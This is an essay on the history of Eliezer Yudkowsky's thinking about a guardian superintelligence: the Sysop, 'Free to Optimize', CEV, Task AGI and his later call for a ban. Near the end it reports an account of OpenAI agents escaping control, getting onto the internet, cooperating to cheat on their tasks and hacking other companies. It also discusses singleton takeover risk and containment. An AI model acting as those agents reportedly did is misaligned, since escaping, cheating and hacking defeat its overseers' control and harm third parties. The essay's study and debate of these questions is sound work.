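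He began with *stare decisis*, the principle that judges should follow earlier decisions. His Orthodox Jewish education had taught him to resent the idea that medieval rabbis were always wiser than modern ones, and he had assumed that lawyers revered the past the same way. Then he learned the usual justification, that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they know how a court will treat them. A judge who reconsidered every question might decide some cases better, but nobody could plan around her rulings. He concluded that the law exists to provide predictable surroundings in which people can improve their own futures, rather than to make the world perfect.

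### The $250 gift

Yudkowsky thought strong help could stop your choices from affecting what happens to you. It could also be so dependable that you stop trying, just as some children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund never become good at anything. A rescuer could pretend that it wouldn't step in before doing so anyway, but he noted that this hadn't worked for the central bankers Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, whom investors expected to save the markets. A superintelligence might lie more convincingly, but people can want to steer their own lives rather than just believe that they do, and a Friendly AI would respect that wish.

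His main example of the lost link is an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It foresees that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You seem to have made 99.975% of the money yourself, but if you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that too and given you the whole million. If it instead gave you $1,000,000 whatever you were going to do and let you keep your earnings as well, your work would affect how much you ended up with.

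| | You work | You do nothing | What your work adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| AI that gives a flat $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, but by Yudkowsky's reasoning it interferes less, because every dollar you earn still adds to what you have.

An obvious objection is that the AI has already left by the time you start work, so if you now stay in bed you will have only $250. Yudkowsky answered with Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which an extremely good predictor offers you a closed box and an open one containing $1,000. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Some people take both because the contents are already fixed. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box, because people who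 decide that way find it full. He reasoned the same way about the gift. If you had decided not to work, the AI would have foreseen it and left you $1,000,000 instead of $250.

Newcomb's problem is relevant only because the AI pays in advance. If it waited until the end of the year and made up any shortfall, even someone who would take both boxes would agree that the work made no difference. A guardian that stays around can always wait, so people have reason to worry about such a guardian whether they would take one box or both.

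Yudkowsky then supposed that the AI gives you $1,000,000 because it wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The payment and the result are the same as with the flat gift, but you again have no influence over the result, since the AI would have paid more if you had been lazier. So how much the AI interferes seems to depend on how it reached its decision. Yudkowsky, or at least one side of an argument he imagined, found this "a bit scary" because it makes people very hard to help. He answered that the method doesn't matter if you want a cure for cancer, but it can matter when the decision is about your own life.

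One commenter suggested a simpler approach, which is to ask what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. This deals with every version of the example without examining the AI's thoughts. It also gives a test for any guardian, which is whether the result changes when the person tries more or less hard.

Another commenter pointed out that your choice still matters under the AI that tops you up. Working hard and receiving a pittance from it is a very different life from receiving a fortune and living in idleness. The AI has taken away your influence over one number. How much influence people lose to a guardian therefore depends on how much it guarantees. If it only kept people from freezing to death, few would miss the influence they had lost, but if it also arranged their careers and marriages, they would have little left to decide.

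The philosopher Toby Ord asked in the comments how someone could have more fun in one of two situations if their brain was in the same state in both. Yudkowsky replied that he meant "fun" as a theory of what is valuable. On this view, someone in love with a real person has something that a man fooled by a puppet lacks, even if the two feel the same. Anyone who thinks that only experiences matter will reject this and see no harm in a secret $250.

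### Improved rules and no meddling gods

Yudkowsky expected people to pray to anything that resembled a god. They don't pray to gravity, because it makes no exceptions, so they learn how it works and design aeroplanes accordingly. He proposed giving people a world with better rules, stable and understandable enough for them to use in shaping their own futures together. It would be "a nicer place to live, but free of meddling gods beyond that", and its rules would be much like the background rules he had described in 2004. He thought there might be a better way to help people, but that any alternative should be at least as good as this one.

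In *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series, he added that the rules should be the same for everyone. Their benefit should come from choosing them well at the start, not from "any optimization pressure applied to individual lives". Under better rules, he suggested, you might still blister your hand on a hot stove, but a moment's inattention would never cripple you for life.

Part of the Sysop Scenario fits the idea of leaving people in charge of their own lives quite well. Everyone would get an equal share of the solar system, regardless of what they had done or were going to do, and would keep whatever they made of it. The share is like the flat $1,000,000 in this way. It would also be larger than any trust fund in history, so it might do nothing to motivate people.

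Unlike gravity, the Sysop would judge each case, checking every command and predicting its effect on other people. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because what matters is the Sysop's aim. When it refuses to fire a man's laser at the house next door, it is protecting his neighbour, not steering the man towards a better life, and he can still decide what to make of his own rocks. The wider duty to prevent involuntary pain and death is harder to reconcile with the essay, because a Sysop that caught a climber every time she slipped would be doing with her safety what the AI did with the money.

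Yudkowsky had changed his mind about predictability. In 2001 he had told Emlyn that what mattered was whether the Sysop would decide correctly, but now he admired judges for following precedent even when they could do better. People could predict most of the Sysop's refusals, and could presumably ask it before trying something unusual. But an answer today is useful for a fifty-year project only if the Sysop will give the same answer in thirty years, and the Sysop he described in 2001 could change its answer whenever it learned something new.

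The Sysop does worst on petitions, because prayers to it would work. It would grant any wish that hurt nobody else, and Brian Atkins thought people could even persuade it to give up its job. In December 2001 Yudkowsky had defended the Sysop by asking when a law of physics had last decided to interfere with a falling rock. By 2009 he was using much the same comparison as a standard for guardians, and a machine that grants wishes doesn't meet it. He had also asked what difference it made, "except to human psychology", whether a Sysop or an altered law of physics kept people safe. *Free to Optimize* supplies an answer, which is that people can get what they want from a Sysop by pleading with it, but from a law of physics only by understanding it.

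A guardian that grants wishes can make effort pointless, even if nobody has to use it. *David Udell's Shortform* describes this problem in *Deep Utopia*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, where learning from books is just masochism if you can ask a benevolent god to put the knowledge painlessly into your head. You can decline, but Yudkowsky thought that an easy way around a challenge makes it feel less real even to people who never take it. He wanted dangerous options to have "correspondingly difficult locks", so that by the time someone could build a gun, they would know what happened if they pulled the trigger. A Sysop could come closer to this by supplying raw materials and letting people work out the rest.

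But a rule that nobody can appeal may be cruel. The polis in *Diaspora* has a stable, simple rule about consent that forbids anyone to rescue the citizen who goes mad. A guardian that heard appeals could help. Yudkowsky's world could instead have a rule against endless, unbearable pain, but something would then have to recognise such pain in minds of every kind.

### Whether the rules need a mind to apply them

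One commenter on *Free to Optimize* suggested that the rules people want might be complicated enough to "effectively require intelligence". Gravity depends on mass and distance, which are easy to define, but these rules refer to things like death, harm and consent, which have no simple definition in physics. If the rules did require intelligence, people would be living under an alien mind after all, which the commenter compared to a friendlier version of Cthulhu, H. P. Lovecraft's monstrous god. It might be better for such a mind to seem like a person, since people are good at reasoning about people.

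Yudkowsky replied that a rule can be complicated and still be easy to predict. The equations of electromagnetism are far shorter than any full description of how a judge thinks, but most people find the judge easier to predict because they can reason in a similar way. Humans had to be able to understand the rules, but not the process that produced them. The commenter accepted this.

The commenter conceded too easily. The reply explains how a superintelligence could choose rules that people understand, but something intelligent would still have to apply a rule about consent to each case. People also predict judges well mainly in ordinary cases. When Bradbury proposed his made-to-order companion, Yudkowsky couldn't say what the right verdict was, let alone predict the Sysop's.

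A later argument about tax in the comments shows how quickly simple rules grow. One reader thought a fair tax code would take about a page, listing rates and a few important deductions. Another asked what counts as income, whether corporations should exist, and when to tax them. A third said a law can be unambiguous or easy for an ordinary person to understand, but not both.

Yudkowsky wanted a constitutional limit on the length of the law, so that one person could read all of it in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. Someone reading 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would get through about 7.2 million words in that time, or about nine King James Bibles. A Sysop might try to be predictable by publishing its decisions and following them as precedents. If one in a million of six billion people brought it a new kind of question each day, it would issue 6,000 rulings daily. At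 a hundred words each, the rulings would reach Yudkowsky's limit in twelve days.

The best achievable arrangement is probably a short set of rules that settles nearly everything, with an intelligence to decide the hard cases. This is close to a Sysop that no longer grants wishes.

### Living beside something greater

In a companion essay, *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky went further and argued that a superintelligence could spoil people's lives without meddling at all. His example was the Culture, a society in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels where superintelligent Minds run everything and the humans are healthy, rich and mostly happy. He imagined a fan suggesting laws to stop big minds from interfering with small ones without consent, which is more or less the Sysop's rule. Yudkowsky replied that he objected to the Minds themselves, because they could do anything important better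 than the humans, who had become minor characters in their own history. The children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia have the same problem, since Aslan, a talking lion, wins the war for them.

This is a considerable change from December 2001, when he had attributed people's dislike of the Sysop to an illusion about tribal chiefs. He now treated the dislike of being overshadowed as a preference that the builders of a superintelligence should respect. He wanted the first superintelligence not to be conscious, partly so that it wouldn't be a new and greater kind of person. Existing people could then grow into Minds themselves, at their own pace.

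A commenter pointed out that this wouldn't keep everyone on the same level for long. Out of six billion people, at least one would want to become a Mind immediately, and everyone else would then live beside a superior being anyway. The Sysop of 2001 would have granted the request. To prevent this, an AI would have to hold that person back because the others weren't ready, which the commenter called "an odd moral stance". It would also severely restrict someone who had harmed nobody.

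### From building a guardian to stopping everyone

Yudkowsky continued to regard CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligence. The CEV entry on LessWrong, the forum he founded, quotes him as saying that where people's wishes diverge, the AI should keep satisfactory options open and "not try to decide itself". In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the explanatory website Arbital, he says the AI should stop a runaway machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want it to, but should let people choose their own pizza toppings.

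But by then he thought CEV was far too difficult for a first attempt. It would give the AI an open-ended mission and a recursive goal. Even an instruction to work out what people would want if they "knew more" depends on values, so the builders would probably first need an AI that could learn what they meant by their instructions. He thought anyone who expected human-level AI within twenty years should begin with something simpler.

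The simpler design was a "Task AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Arbital's *AI alignment* defines it as an advanced AI that pursues a series of limited goals given by its user, unlike an autonomous AGI, which neither needs nor accepts further direction. A Task AGI would do a fairly simple job that removed the immediate danger. Everyone in the project could agree to attempt CEV with their second AI.

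The Sysop and CEV are both autonomous by this definition. Autonomous AIs are the hardest kind to build, but they give their programmers the least opportunity to seize the future for themselves. A Task AGI leaves people in charge, but only the people who give it tasks. Yudkowsky later accepted more of the danger that had worried him in 2004 because he had become much less confident that anyone could avoid it.

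Yudkowsky's confidence had fallen further by 2023, when he agreed with a critic, Thomas Cederborg, about a flaw in one way of bargaining between people's wishes. In this method, each person starts with an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. A 1% chance of hell then outweighs a 99% chance of heaven, so the 1% can demand almost anything in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who might miss this flaw, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He added that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't try, even with a long time to think.

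By 2025 Yudkowsky was saying that nobody should build a superintelligence. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, expected human extinction if researchers built one with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", and wanted governments to respond aggressively. In January 2026 he debated More, Vita-More and Sandberg, whom he knew from the Extropians list. Mindplex reports that he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that didn't comply. He would reportedly call this a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war. Other participants preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards and a "technological immune system", an idea similar to one Sandberg had mentioned in 2001.

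In September, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, looked back on the year since the book of the same name appeared. (So8res is Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky.) They described AI agents at OpenAI that broke loose in May, got onto the internet, cooperated to cheat on their tasks, and by July were hacking other companies. OpenAI couldn't control these agents, even though they were much weaker than a Sysop would be.

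### One machine or none

Axio, the pseudonymous writer who recalled hearing Yudkowsky propose a Sysop around 2001, thinks Yudkowsky's old and new positions share a mistake. According to the summary in *The Sysop and the Cassandra*, he regards both "one AI for all" and "no AI at all" as absolutism. He holds that nobody can shut off agency by decree, whether through a Sysop or a ban, because agency always branches and adapts. He would rather encourage the branches of the future in which people survive and flourish. Axio Archive's *All Posts* dates his post to 12 September 2025, four days before the book came out.

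Yudkowsky's own reasons suggest a good reply to the charge that he went from one extreme to another. Both positions follow from his belief that a single hostile superintelligence could kill everyone. In 2000 he thought programmers had perhaps a 30% chance of building a good one, and that others would destroy the world if those programmers waited, so he wanted to build it quickly. He now thinks present methods have almost no chance of producing a good one, so he wants everyone to stop. The warning in *The Problem* also applies only to superintelligence built with current understanding and methods, so "no AI at all" overstates it.

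Axio's own standard doesn't rule out a ban either. If the aim is to increase the share of futures in which people survive, a treaty that worked would do that. His claim that agency always adapts amounts to a prediction that the treaty would fail. That prediction may be true, but it depends on chips, inspectors and governments, and calling the policy absolutist doesn't support it.

According to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, the computer scientist Mark Miller argued in a debate with Yudkowsky that the greatest danger was a superintelligent "singleton", a single AI that nobody could oppose, and that a pause in AI development would make one more likely. If the law-abiding projects stopped and a secret one carried on, the secret one could finish with no close rivals. The pause might then produce a Sysop that nobody had tried to make friendly.

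Miller wants to spread power widely and preserve human institutions as AI develops. Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller* lists the debate's topics, including seL4, an operating system core with a mathematical proof of correctness, and Rowhammer, an attack that bypasses a computer's permissions by physically disturbing its memory. Both bear on whether a Sysop could contain hostile minds with perfect software. Rivals and secure systems would help if people can control some of the AIs. If people can control none of them, as Yudkowsky now expects, several AIs would be no safer than one, and the secret project would kill everyone with or without competitors.

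Axio has a point about enforcement, since a treaty backed by bombers is also a power that stops people everywhere from doing something. In some ways the treaty would meet the standard of *Free to Optimize* better than the Sysop did. Its main rule would be short and the same for everyone, it would leave the rest of people's lives alone, and governments could amend it. But humans would run it, and in 2000 Yudkowsky had rejected a government chip for that reason and offered the Sysop as the incorruptible alternative. He presumably accepts human enforcers now because he no longer believes that anyone knows how to build an incorruptible one.
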